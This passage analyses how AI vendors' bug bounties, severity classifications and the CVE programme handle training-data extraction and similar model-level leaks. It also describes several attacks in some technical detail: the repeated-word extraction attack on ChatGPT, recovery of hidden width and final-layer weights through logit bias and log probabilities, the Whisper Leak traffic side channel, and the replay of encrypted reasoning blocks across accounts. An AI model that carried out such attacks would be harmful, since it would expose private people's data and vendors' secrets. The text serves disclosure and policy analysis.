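Someone who has extracted training data from a chatbot must first find out whether the vendor accepts such reports. Some vendors publish both the scope of their bug bounty and a severity classification, which their staff use to decide how urgent a report is. Problems not covered by these rules can usually be reported through a form, an email address or a feedback button. Vendors' rules on extracted training data differ considerably, partly because vendors disagree about whether a model's output can be a security flaw.

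### OpenAI's exclusion of model responses

OpenAI launched its bug bounty on 11 April 2023, three months before Milad Nasr noticed ChatGPT's strange replies. OpenAI (2023) offered between $200 and $20,000 per finding and left the detailed rules to Bugcrowd, which hosts the programme. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, those rules put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless an issue also had a directly verifiable security impact on a covered service. OpenAI explained that model safety issues were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often took substantial research to address. People could still report them on a separate form.

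OpenAI seems to have been thinking mainly of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Training data extraction fits the wording of the exclusion, because the data leaks in a response, but it fits the reasoning less well. When a chatbot reveals a stranger's phone number, that person loses confidentiality, which is a traditional security concern. The rules did not make clear whether such a loss counted as a security impact on ChatGPT or only as harm to a person outside it.

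Under the same programme, OpenAI also promised credit for a unique vulnerability that "leads to a code or configuration change", as Pringle reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (2023). The filter that OpenAI later used against repeated tokens was surely such a change. The repeated-word attack therefore led to the kind of change that OpenAI had promised to credit, although the programme excluded that class of finding.

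Participants also had to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised their release. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told TechTarget that the requirement was "shortsighted", and that the public should know about risks the company chose not to fix. Her objection is especially strong for model-level flaws, which a vendor may be unable to fix. Nasr and colleagues had set their own 90-day deadline and could publish whether or not OpenAI was ready, which the bounty's rules would not have allowed.

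### Microsoft's scale for leaked training data

Microsoft took a different approach in August 2023, when *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced a category called inferential information disclosure. It covers attacks that use the model itself to infer something about its training data, its weights or another person's input. The attacker may need only the model's ordinary interface. If somebody instead obtains the data because a storage account is misconfigured, Microsoft uses its older category, information disclosure.

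A year before the attack on GPT-2, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) had already written a guide to help Microsoft's engineers assess security problems in machine learning, and it included attacks that reconstruct private training data. Their example was an attacker who recovers the data behind a facial recognition system by querying it about known or guessed names.

Microsoft grades an attack on training data by what the attacker learns and by how confidential the data is.

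| What the attacker learns | Confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of a training record (training data reconstruction) | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Missing details of a record the attacker partly knows (attribute inference) | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Whether a record was in the training data (membership inference) | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Sensitive facts about the training data as a whole (property inference) | Moderate | Low | Low |

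The repeated-word attack is a case of training data reconstruction. In Microsoft's example of reconstruction, the attacker produces a sufficiently accurate copy of a record and could not have done so without access to the model. A strict reading would exclude any text the attacker could have found with a search engine, but the scale has a grade for public data. Microsoft offers its examples for reference only, so the grade probably matters more than the example.

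Microsoft counts a finding only if an attacker can be confident enough that the inferred data is correct, but it gives no figure for the confidence required. The 2023 results show that a lot could depend on that figure. An attacker without the researchers' corpus could not reliably have told memorized prose from invented prose, but most outputs that seemed to contain real personal details did contain them.

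Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is to carry out. The grade doesn't depend on whether Microsoft can fix the flaw, so memorization that only retraining could remove can still rate as "Important". A grade alone doesn't guarantee a payment.

### Google's line between public and private text

Google published its reporting criteria on 26 October 2023, while the ChatGPT attack was still under embargo. Google (2023) made training data extraction a separate category. It accepted attacks that reconstructed training items and leaked "sensitive, non-public information", but excluded the extraction of "nonsensitive/public information".

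The category's definition treats "membership inference" as another name for extraction. Microsoft rightly separates the two, because learning that a hospital record was in the training data is different from obtaining a copy of it. The definition also covers only verbatim copies, so a strict reading would exclude the near-copies that made up most of the memorized text in Google's later tests of Gemma 3.

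A more serious difficulty is how to classify a phone number that is sensitive to its owner but appears on an obscure web page. It does not qualify for the accepted group because it is public, but its sensitivity means it does not obviously belong in the excluded group either. Most of the personal details in the 2023 outputs were probably of this kind, since the researchers confirmed them against collections of public web text.

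Google's criteria make a leak hard for outsiders to prove. An outsider usually shows that a model memorized text by finding the same text online, but this also shows that the text is public and therefore out of scope. If the text is private, the outsider has nothing to compare it with, and only the vendor can confirm the leak. There are ways around this, such as asking the person named in the output or finding an old copy of a page that its owner has since taken down. Still, the criteria work well only if Google will search its training data for reporters who can't prove a leak themselves, as OpenAI did for the GPT-2 researchers.

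Google put these criteria in its programme for abuse, not in its main programme for security bugs. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when somebody uses it in an unexpected way. For example, a social network might let people upload their contacts to see which friends have joined. A spammer could upload millions of numbers to learn which are real, and the remedy is to limit how many numbers each person can check.

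Google acknowledged that such risks are often inherent in a feature and that switching the feature off is often the wrong answer. Its rules therefore accepted flaws that the company could only make harder to exploit, and memorization can fairly be described that way. Google paid between $100 and $13,337, depending on the likely harm and the probability of an attack, and gave only public credit for the least serious reports.

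### Meta's broader wording

Meta opened its generative AI features to bounty hunters in 2023 and gave more detail the following year about which findings it wanted. In *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), Meta welcomes reports that demonstrate "integral privacy or security issues" with its language models, and gives training data extraction as an example. The scope on Meta's bounty site uses nearly the same words.

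The wording does not exclude public text, but much depends on the word "integral", which presumably means that the problem must lie in the model and not just in an unpleasant reply. Someone could easily present an extracted home address as a privacy or security issue, but would have trouble doing so with a software licence. A report on one of Meta's open-weight models would mainly help with the next version.

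### Google's new AI programme

In October 2025 Google moved its AI criteria out of the abuse programme and into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. By then it had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related findings. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, promised a single set of rules and rewards for both security and abuse. Training data extraction easily falls within the new programme's scope, which, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, covers issues in which interaction with a language model or other generative AI is integral.

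It is less clear that extraction still qualifies for a reward. Kotsovinos and Flynn do not mention it, and it is not on the list of eligible attacks in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The closest item covers attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval, for which Google pays up to $15,000 in its main products. This seems to describe attacks on a user's own data, such as a hidden instruction that makes an AI assistant forward the user's email. It seems to fit extraction poorly, because a person whose phone number a model memorized had no chance to approve its release.

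The published list is open-ended, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so Google's reviewers might still accept such a leak. They might instead treat it as a content problem. Google excludes content problems, including jailbreaks, from the programme and asks people to report them with each product's feedback button. The button records details, such as the model version, that Kotsovinos and Flynn say Google's safety teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". In 2023 a researcher could cite a table row that named training data extraction, but under the new programme they would have to argue that the leak fits a broader category.

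### OpenAI's safety bounty

OpenAI added a second public bounty on 25 March 2026, for abuse and safety risks that need not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. OpenAI (2026) lists several kinds of eligible finding, many of them about AI agents that act for a user. The list does not include extraction of training data, but it does include model responses that reveal proprietary information related to the model's reasoning. OpenAI's models write out intermediate steps while they work on a problem, and the company shows users only part of that text.

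So OpenAI will consider paying for reports of responses that reveal the company's secrets, but it makes no explicit offer to pay for reports of responses that reveal a private person's. The reason may be technical, since hidden reasoning is text the model has just written, which OpenAI's software can try to withhold, while memorized text is stored in the weights and can appear in any reply. But the two look alike to someone reporting them, and OpenAI can filter both before they reach the user.

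Other findings can qualify case by case if they show a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". According to the rules quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI wants to pay for bug fixes, not "general product improvements". OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for serious problems that a reporter can reproduce consistently, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

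The repeated-word attack would have been a borderline case. It had an obvious discrete remedy, since OpenAI could block the prompt, but it was less consistent, because its success depended on which word was repeated and varied between attempts. For reports of hidden text hijacking someone's AI agent, OpenAI requires the attack to succeed at least half the time. If it applied that threshold to extraction, a reporter would need to specify what counts as success, because a thousand queries would reliably produce someone's phone number, but any particular number might almost never come out twice.

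### Anthropic's bounty and its email address

Anthropic runs its public bug bounty on HackerOne. The rules dated May 2026 limit the programme to Anthropic's infrastructure and code. They exclude issues with "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. The rules do not mention training data extraction, but the exclusion probably covers it because the attacker receives the extracted text as a model response.

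The same rules list an email address for reporting safety issues, jailbreaks and similar concerns, and say that reports should include enough detail to replicate the problem. This continues an arrangement from when Anthropic invited experienced researchers to apply for a closed bounty on jailbreaks and gave everyone else an address for reporting safety problems.

Some of Anthropic's conditions for research suit code much better than models. Researchers must not exploit a flaw more than is needed to prove it exists, and must not retain the data they collect. One line from a customer database is enough to show that the database is open, so a researcher can stop there. But Nasr and colleagues had to keep and check thousands of ChatGPT's replies to show that it was leaking training data, because a single odd reply proves very little. Anthropic's promise not to take legal action applies to people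 who follow its conditions, so anyone planning a similar study would be wise to ask the company first.

Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it.

### Mozilla's bounty for other companies' models

The 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN) is Mozilla's bounty program for flaws in widely used models, most of which belong to other companies. Its October 2026 terms require an eligible model bug to exist in the model itself, "as opposed to the software ecosystem around the model". This requirement nearly matches the definition of a model-level flaw and is the opposite of Anthropic's rule.

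The examples in the terms leave out training data, though they are not meant to be complete. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, its page for bounty hunters, lists "exfiltration of training data" as high severity, worth $5,000. The pages differ on other findings too, such as getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions, which earns $2,500 on that page and $100 in 0DIN's *Program Scope*. A researcher can send a short summary before handing over the details, and 0DIN aims to reply within three business days on whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it would pay.

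A finding must also affect the latest generation of a model. The 2023 attack might not have qualified under that rule, because it did not work on GPT-4.

0DIN's publication timetable may matter more than the money. 0DIN gives vendors up to 120 days to fix an application flaw but sets no limit for a model flaw. It publishes a model flaw only once it decides that the flaw "no longer materially impacts mainstream models", and researchers who sign a contract must stay silent until then. The delay is understandable where many companies' models share a weakness that no single vendor can fix. But a vendor could take years to deal with memorization without facing a deadline like Project Zero's.

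### Three leaked texts under eight sets of rules

The 2023 attack extracted many kinds of text, and the rules treat them differently. Suppose each vendor's own model emits three texts word for word: the terms of service of a well-known website, a private person's phone number from an obscure web page, and a recent poem still in copyright. (The team's own example of a poem, "The Raven", is in the public domain.) The table gives the most likely outcome for each text under each set of rules. Several entries are judgements about loose wording, and a vendor could decide otherwise.

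| Rules | Terms of service | Phone number | Poem in copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2023 | Excluded | Probably excluded | Excluded |
| Microsoft, August 2023 (severity only) | Low | Important if confidential, Low if public | Low if public |
| Google, October 2023 | Excluded | Accepted only if not public | Excluded |
| Meta, 2024 | Doubtful | Probably accepted | Doubtful |
| Google, October 2025 | Probably excluded | Unclear | Probably excluded |
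| OpenAI, March 2026 | Probably excluded | Case by case | Probably excluded |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Probably excluded | Probably excluded | Probably excluded |
| 0DIN, October 2026 | Doubtful | Probably accepted | Depends on the model |

No vendor's rules clearly accept a report that a model reproduces a website's terms of service, which seems reasonable because reproducing them harms no one. The output is still useful evidence, because a model that can reproduce 4,000 characters of those terms has memorized text, and a report could use that to argue that it has probably memorized private details as well. None of the rules gives much weight to this kind of inference.

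The poem is hard to report for a different reason, which is copyright. In 2023 Google sent copyright complaints to a separate channel, and 0DIN refuses jailbreaks that produce copyrighted text for some models, including Amazon's Nova and xAI's Grok 4, but lists no such exception for OpenAI's. Security teams have some reason to avoid copyright questions, because they can judge whether a secret has leaked but are poorly placed to decide whether a quotation is lawful. Yet the same flaw produces both the poem and the phone number, so a vendor that sends the two reports to different departments may not realise they have a common cause.

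The phone number is the hardest case, and much of the disagreement depends on whether a vendor treats everything on the web as public. If it does, Microsoft's grade falls from "Important" to "Low" and Google's 2023 criteria exclude the leak. A better test would be whether the model makes the number easier to obtain than it was. It often does if the number was on a page that its owner deleted years ago, but often doesn't if the number is on a shop's home page.

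### Whether a report needs a discrete fix

Vendors have a practical reason for paying only when they can make a definite repair. The 2023 attack recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200. If OpenAI had paid its minimum bounty of $200 for each passage as a separate bug, it would have owed over $2 million, and the model would still have contained the text. Vendors that offer bounties also promise outsiders a reasonably quick decision from security engineers, who can fix code but usually can't retrain a model.

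Anthropic pays a single bounty for multiple vulnerabilities that come from one underlying issue, and any vendor could solve part of this problem by applying that rule to memorization. But every vendor already knows that language models memorize text, so a vendor that treated memorization in general as the underlying issue could dismiss all later reports as duplicates. Google's 2023 criteria excluded issues Google already knew about, and under a strict reading they might have excluded an attack like Dropbox's, which exposed the same weakness as the first attack.

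Tying rewards to fixes also favours shallow findings. A researcher who finds that one odd prompt leaks data can recommend blocking it, which is the kind of discrete fix OpenAI requires. But if the researcher shows that the model has memorized private details that many prompts might extract, there is little to recommend except changes to training. The second report is more important, but it looks more like a request for general product improvements.

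*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bounties suit safety flaws well. Many people already look for such flaws and post them on social media for fun, and a reward might persuade them to tell the developer. The developer could then keep the flaw out of future models, or might halt the release of an especially risky model. On this view, a report can be worth paying for even when nobody can patch the current model. The repeated-word attack supports this view, since people were publicly posting the strange replies in August 2023 without knowing what they had found.

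Whether a flaw can be fixed seems a reasonable basis for setting the size of a payment, but a poor one for deciding whether a finding is a vulnerability. Microsoft grades leaks without considering whether they can be fixed, and Google ran a bounty for two years that included risks it expected to reduce but not eliminate. OpenAI's original reason for excluding model responses also doesn't apply well to the repeated-word attack, because the company found a direct way to block it.

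### Reporting without a reward

People can still report excluded flaws to the vendor. OpenAI acted on the 2023 attack even though its bounty rules excluded model responses. OpenAI had a separate form for such problems, Anthropic has an email address for them, and Google and Microsoft ask people to report out-of-scope issues through their products. The critics' claim that serious flaws have no reporting channel is therefore too strong.

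Their case is stronger on how vendors handle a report after receiving it. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports of technical vulnerabilities within three business days, share noteworthy progress and agree on a publication date. It excludes problems with model behaviour and content from that policy and directs them to "dedicated channels", without describing what a reporter can expect there. Anthropic makes similar promises to people who report vulnerabilities, but does not specify whether these apply to reports sent to its model safety address.

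A feedback button is particularly unsuitable for reporting extraction because it attaches a complaint to one conversation. A single reply in which ChatGPT repeats "poem" and then prints an email signature looks like a harmless malfunction. The 2023 team needed a draft paper to explain why the behaviour was not harmless. They could also approach OpenAI as established researchers, an advantage that an ordinary user who noticed the same behaviour would lack. Some researchers have since proposed a common reporting system that would accept flaws whether or not they met a vendor's definition of a vulnerability.

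## 2024 to 2026: disclosures that changes to the service could fix

A vendor can sometimes stop a leak that begins in a model's design by changing a feature of its programming interface. Google and OpenAI did this in early 2024, after researchers found a way to measure the companies' models and copy part of the weights through the public interfaces. A vendor that pays only for flaws with a discrete fix may therefore still pay for some flaws in the model itself.

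### Finding a model's size from its scores

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the last step of a language model's calculation. By that point, the model has reduced the prompt to a list of numbers called a hidden state. The length of the list, h, is the model's hidden width, which is a rough guide to its overall size. The model multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, W, with one row for each token in its vocabulary and h columns:

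z = W s.

Here s is the hidden state, and z contains one score for each token. Software then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

The scores therefore cannot all vary independently. Suppose a model has four tokens and a width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A hidden state (a, b) produces the scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b.

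| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Third | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can work out that the third row is twice the first plus the second. Every new prompt will produce a row that is some mixture of the first two. The number of independent rows, called the rank, can never exceed the width, and with enough varied prompts the two will almost always be equal.

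Computers round numbers, so real rows are never exact mixtures of each other. The researchers therefore calculated the singular values, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction. For the three rows above, these are 15.1, 3.3 and 0. Rounding would make the last value tiny instead of zero, so an attacker finds the sharpest drop and counts the values before it. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values.

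The same calculation recovers W itself, apart from one ambiguity. Mixing the columns of W together and reversing the mixing in the hidden states leaves the scores unchanged, so no one can tell from the scores alone which version of W the vendor uses.

### What the interface gave away

No commercial interface that the researchers knew of returned every score. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also had a feature called logit bias, which let customers steer a model towards or away from particular words by adding a bias of up to 100 to the scores of chosen tokens.

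The attack combined the two features. A large bias on four tokens pushed them into the top five, alongside the token that would normally have come first. Let B be the bias, and let yᵢ and yᵣ be the reported log probabilities of a boosted token and the usual top token. Then

zᵢ − zᵣ = yᵢ − yᵣ − B.

If B is 100 and the interface reports −0.1 for the boosted token and −95 for the top one, the boosted token's normal score is 5.1 below the top score. Repeating this for other tokens, four at a time, reveals all the scores relative to the top one. To find only the width, an attacker needs the scores of a number of tokens slightly larger than the width.

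| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers withheld the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths at OpenAI's request, and they deleted the data from the attack. They had copied only one layer, a small part of each model, and saw no obvious way to reach the layers before it and no immediate practical use for the stolen layer.

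Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who had independently found almost the same method, soon published an estimate of the withheld width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs could only have made the drop come later.

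Finlayson and colleagues also doubted that vendors needed to fix the leak. The pattern in a model's scores works like a fingerprint, so customers could use it to check whether a vendor had quietly replaced a model or was passing off somebody else's as its own. The objection is reasonable because a leaked width exposes the vendor's trade secret, while a leaked phone number harms someone who may never have used the service.

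### Restricting one combination of features

Carlini's team had the idea in 2020 but did not realise until October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. The researchers' summary, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says they notified vendors in December. They also notified some vendors whose services were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. Google changed its interface after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

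Both companies limited customers' ability to use logit bias and log probabilities together. A developer noticed in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the reported probabilities. Anthropic had nothing to fix because it had never offered logit bias.

The restriction made the attack require more queries but did not prevent it. An attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model outputs it, then narrow down the threshold by trial and error. In the 2024 tests, the most precise method without log probabilities needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the original attack. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how this method, combined with the top token's probability, could still reveal any other token's probability through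 OpenAI's interface. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered a small model's entire final layer, with the usual ambiguity, using only the tokens it output under different biases.

OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models. Google seems to have removed log probabilities, the other half of the combination, from its recent models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply to J_Kvt says that Gemini 3 models intentionally return no log probabilities, but gives no reason. Log probabilities can also reveal the number format in which a model calculates its scores. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the format from 20 log probabilities returned by a single request.

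The models still have the mathematical property that the attack exploits. Removing it would require a different kind of final layer, which could mean training a new model. Carlini's team also suggested adding fake dimensions filled with noise to make a model look wider than it is. The property exposes no secret in an open-weight model, because anyone can read the width from the downloaded files.

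### Conversation topics visible through encryption

Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each piece of text as soon as the model has written it. Encryption hides the words from anyone watching the connection, such as an internet provider or somebody on the same café Wi-Fi. It does not hide their length, because it makes each piece longer by a constant amount. An observer can therefore record the size of each piece and the delays between pieces.

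In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both of Microsoft, trained classifiers to guess from these patterns whether someone had asked about a particular topic. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They projected that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, an observer could identify a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the models.

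That projection may be overstated. The test used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, a classifier that caught a fifth of the real cases would be wrong about five of every six conversations it flagged. But the attack improved with more training data, and a government or internet provider could collect far more of it than two researchers could.

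The leak depended heavily on how each company delivered replies. When OpenAI hosted GPT-4.1 mini, the classifier was projected to catch a fifth of the cases with no false alarms. When Microsoft hosted it, fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations would have been real cases. If both companies ran the same weights, the difference must have come from the service around the model.

McDonald and Bar Or began disclosing the flaw in June 2025. They report notifying 28 providers, although the 28 models they tested came from only 11. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined to fix the flaw, and several never replied despite repeated reminders. The researchers published in November without naming either group, so customers of other services could not tell whether their provider had refused, ignored the report or was still working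 on it.

By then the providers had had about five months, well over the usual 90 days. The general problem was also already public, because other researchers had shown in 2024 how to reconstruct replies from the sizes of encrypted pieces. The internet company Cloudflare had responded by adding text of random length to each piece.

OpenAI and Microsoft adopted the same remedy. When the researchers tested it on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, the classifier's precision fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. Precision here is the share of flagged conversations that really concern the topic, averaged over all the classifier's possible settings. The classifier would do much worse on real traffic, where the topic would be far rarer than in the test. In the main experiment, a classifier that scored 93.4% on the same service would have been right about only 1.5% of the conversations it flagged, if it caught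 a fifth of the real cases and the topic came up in one of every 10,000 conversations. The researchers' view that the padded replies probably no longer pose a practical risk therefore seems reasonable.

Padding disguises the sizes but not the delays. Sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, though users see the text arrive in larger chunks. Adding dummy messages also helped, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. These remedies don't change the weights, and none completely hides the pattern, because the model still writes one token at a time and encryption still reveals length.

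### Hidden reasoning in encrypted blocks

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hide most of the intermediate reasoning that their models write before answering. Their interfaces often send this text to the customer's software as an encrypted block instead of storing it between requests. The software returns the block with the next message so that the model can continue.

The cryptographer Matthew Green found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's services accepted encrypted reasoning blocks from other conversations and even from other customers' accounts (Green 2026, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*). In one test with OpenAI, a model reasoned about a social security number, and the number reappeared when Green replayed the block in a different account. He concluded that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers. But he could not reliably extract information that the original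 model had been told to keep secret.

Green reported this to both companies through their bug bounty programs. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the finding, and he sent his test scripts too late. Anthropic saw no security implications, though it said it might add a warning to its documentation. Green thought this was mostly fair, but still urged both companies to tie the blocks to an account and a conversation. He published his findings on 29 May 2026.

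Within about two months, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) had turned the weakness into a working attack, described in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. They found that many blocks also worked with other models from the same vendor. The vendors' weaker models were less well protected against revealing hidden reasoning, so an attacker could use one to read what a stronger model had written. The researchers had no original text to compare with the results, but the recovered text was usually about as long as the reasoning the vendor had billed for, which suggests it was nearly complete.

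The attack also exposed customers' secrets. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, including encrypted blocks that they cannot read. The team decoded the blocks in 6,708 public logs and found sensitive information in 328 of them. The logs of genuine users contained 62 API keys, which give software access to an account, and 33 passwords. Some of the leaked details did not appear in the visible conversation. Asking an agent to remove private details from a log could make the leak worse, because the agent sometimes listed those details in its hidden reasoning first.

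Panfilov and colleagues write that "the providers" had not acknowledged any security implications in Green's findings. Green attributes that view only to Anthropic. All three vendors acknowledged the later report, and by August the researchers could no longer run their attacks. In a shorter account, Panfilov and colleagues explain that the vendors had largely fixed the problem by checking blocks more strictly, for example by accepting a block only in the conversation and with the model that produced it. Green had recommended much the same fix before anyone had demonstrated serious harm.

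Even so, someone may find a way to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning, because the model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it. The researchers advise people to remove the blocks before sharing logs, and to treat anything in logs they have already shared as exposed.

Green had also reported a second leak, which better encryption would not stop. He gave a model a secret string of ones and zeros, then asked it to do a long calculation if a particular digit was one and a short calculation if it was zero. The visible answer was the same either way, but the response time revealed the digit. Stopping this leak would mean preventing the model from reasoning about the secret. Green thought this would be difficult because deciding what to avoid can itself require reasoning.

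### Why these leaks were easier to stop

Where a leak originates doesn't reliably show where a vendor can fix it. Hidden width is part of a model's design, but restricting two interface features made it much harder to measure. Memorized text is harder to contain because it appears in the model's replies, which customers pay for. A vendor can filter those replies but can't switch them off as it can an optional feature.

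A fix in a service protects only that service's users, as with OpenAI's filters against repeated words. Two companies in the Whisper Leak tests, Groq and Lambda, hosted Meta's open-weight Llama models. They could pad or group their streamed replies without Meta's help, but each had to make the change itself.

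## 2024 to 2026: identifiers, databases and flaw reports

A company that hosts someone else's model can fix its own service only if it hears about the flaw. For ordinary software, it would look for a CVE identifier. The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT appears to have neither a CVE identifier nor an entry in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue that accepts reports about any AI system. Anyone who wants to know which model leaked data, how badly, and whether it still does has to piece the answer together from research papers, company blogs and news reports.

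### What the CVE rules would allow

The CVE Program leaves most decisions to numbering authorities, which are organisations, often vendors, that assign identifiers within an agreed scope. Under its rules, they must not base a decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules list AI, machine learning and cloud services as examples.

To qualify, a flaw must be a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also mentions the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A chatbot that gives out a stranger's phone number in reply to an odd request seems to fit. OpenAI did not want its models to do this. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* notes that GPT-4's technical report describes aligning that model not to emit training data. The model that leaked was gpt-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI presumably wanted the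 same from both.

The rules also work fairly well for a model that runs only on its vendor's servers. Its record is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service" and can identify the affected product by date as well as version, which helps when a vendor changes a model without renaming it.

The number of identifiers the attack would need is harder to determine. Products share one identifier if they share the vulnerable code, and otherwise should have separate ones. If weights count as code, one identifier would cover every product built on gpt-3.5-turbo. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which leaked training data under a similar attack, would have its own.

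Nasr and colleagues had also named two underlying vulnerabilities, memorization and divergence. The rules treat conditions that depend on each other as one vulnerability, and conditions that a vendor could fix independently as two. The repeated-word leak needed both, which suggests one identifier. But fine-tuning also extracted memorized text without divergence, which suggests two. A numbering authority that is unsure should assign only one.

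Dropbox's two-token prompt probably would not have received a new identifier. Under the rules, bypassing a defence known to be imperfect should not normally count as a vulnerability, and OpenAI's filter for repeated tokens was such a defence. When a fix is incomplete, the authority can use the existing identifier for the remaining flaw. The most sensible record would therefore describe the memorized text in gpt-3.5-turbo and list each prompt that extracted it. A record of only the prompt "repeat this word forever" would have appeared resolved once OpenAI blocked that prompt.

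Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that Anthropic became a numbering authority on 28 July 2026, with a scope that includes its software and services. Because a vendor with this role is the first to assess flaws in its own products, Anthropic would be the first to decide whether a leak from its Claude models should get an identifier.

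If a flaw is already public and the vendor declines to assign an identifier, or does not answer within 72 hours, an organisation higher up in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists. Since August 2026, numbering authorities must also offer a way to request an identifier without terms that would interfere with publishing a record. A finder should therefore not have to accept a bug bounty's secrecy rules to get an identifier.

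### NVIDIA's case against identifiers for models

NVIDIA, a chip company with a team that tests AI systems by attacking them, thinks CVE identifiers should not be assigned to models. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* classes memorization, like bias, as a statistical property of models and concludes that it is not a vulnerability under the CVE definition. On this view, reproducing training data is normal behavior for a model, and the fault lies with an application that lets strangers send the model unlimited queries or doesn't check its replies.

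NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the badly written website gets the CVE identifier. The comparison does not hold for repairs, because the owner of a database knows what is in it and can delete a row, whereas a developer who builds an application on gpt-3.5-turbo does not know whose phone numbers the model has memorized and cannot remove them.

NVIDIA's recommendation to apply differential privacy "at the system level" has the same difficulty. Differential privacy, as Google used it for VaultGemma, is a way of training the weights, which only the company that trains the model can do.

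NVIDIA also proposes a more useful test, based on whether a problem is specific enough to one model that an identifier would help people identify and remedy it. An identifier for "language models memorize text" would fail this test, for much the same reason that CERT/CC's analysts gave in 2020 for not numbering a whole training method. The 2023 attack fits the test better because it extracted far more from gpt-3.5-turbo than from the open models in the same study. A company using gpt-3.5-turbo could have responded with measures such as filtering replies or switching models.

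NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model whose training data an attacker has poisoned with malicious examples. It reasons that the poisoned weights are a discrete object that people can track. But the weights of gpt-3.5-turbo are just as discrete. The main difference is that the phone numbers are there by accident, like most software bugs, and the CVE definition does not require a flaw to be deliberate.

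### A working group's unfinished guidance

The CVE Program has had a working group on AI since August 2024. A survey on when AI flaws should get identifiers had "surprisingly mixed results", according to CVE Program (2025) notes dated 22 January 2025. The group published a blog post on the question on 18 February and was working with a similar group at CWE, according to that month's CVE Program (2025) notes.

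By 1 October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook and presented it to the programme's board. The CVE Board (2025) minutes list the playbook's main subjects as prompt injection, in which a model mistakes outside text for instructions, and bugs that let a model file run hidden code when somebody opens it. The group told the board that most problems arise in applications, not in the models. This is close to NVIDIA's position, though "most" allows exceptions. The group does not seem to have published the playbook since.

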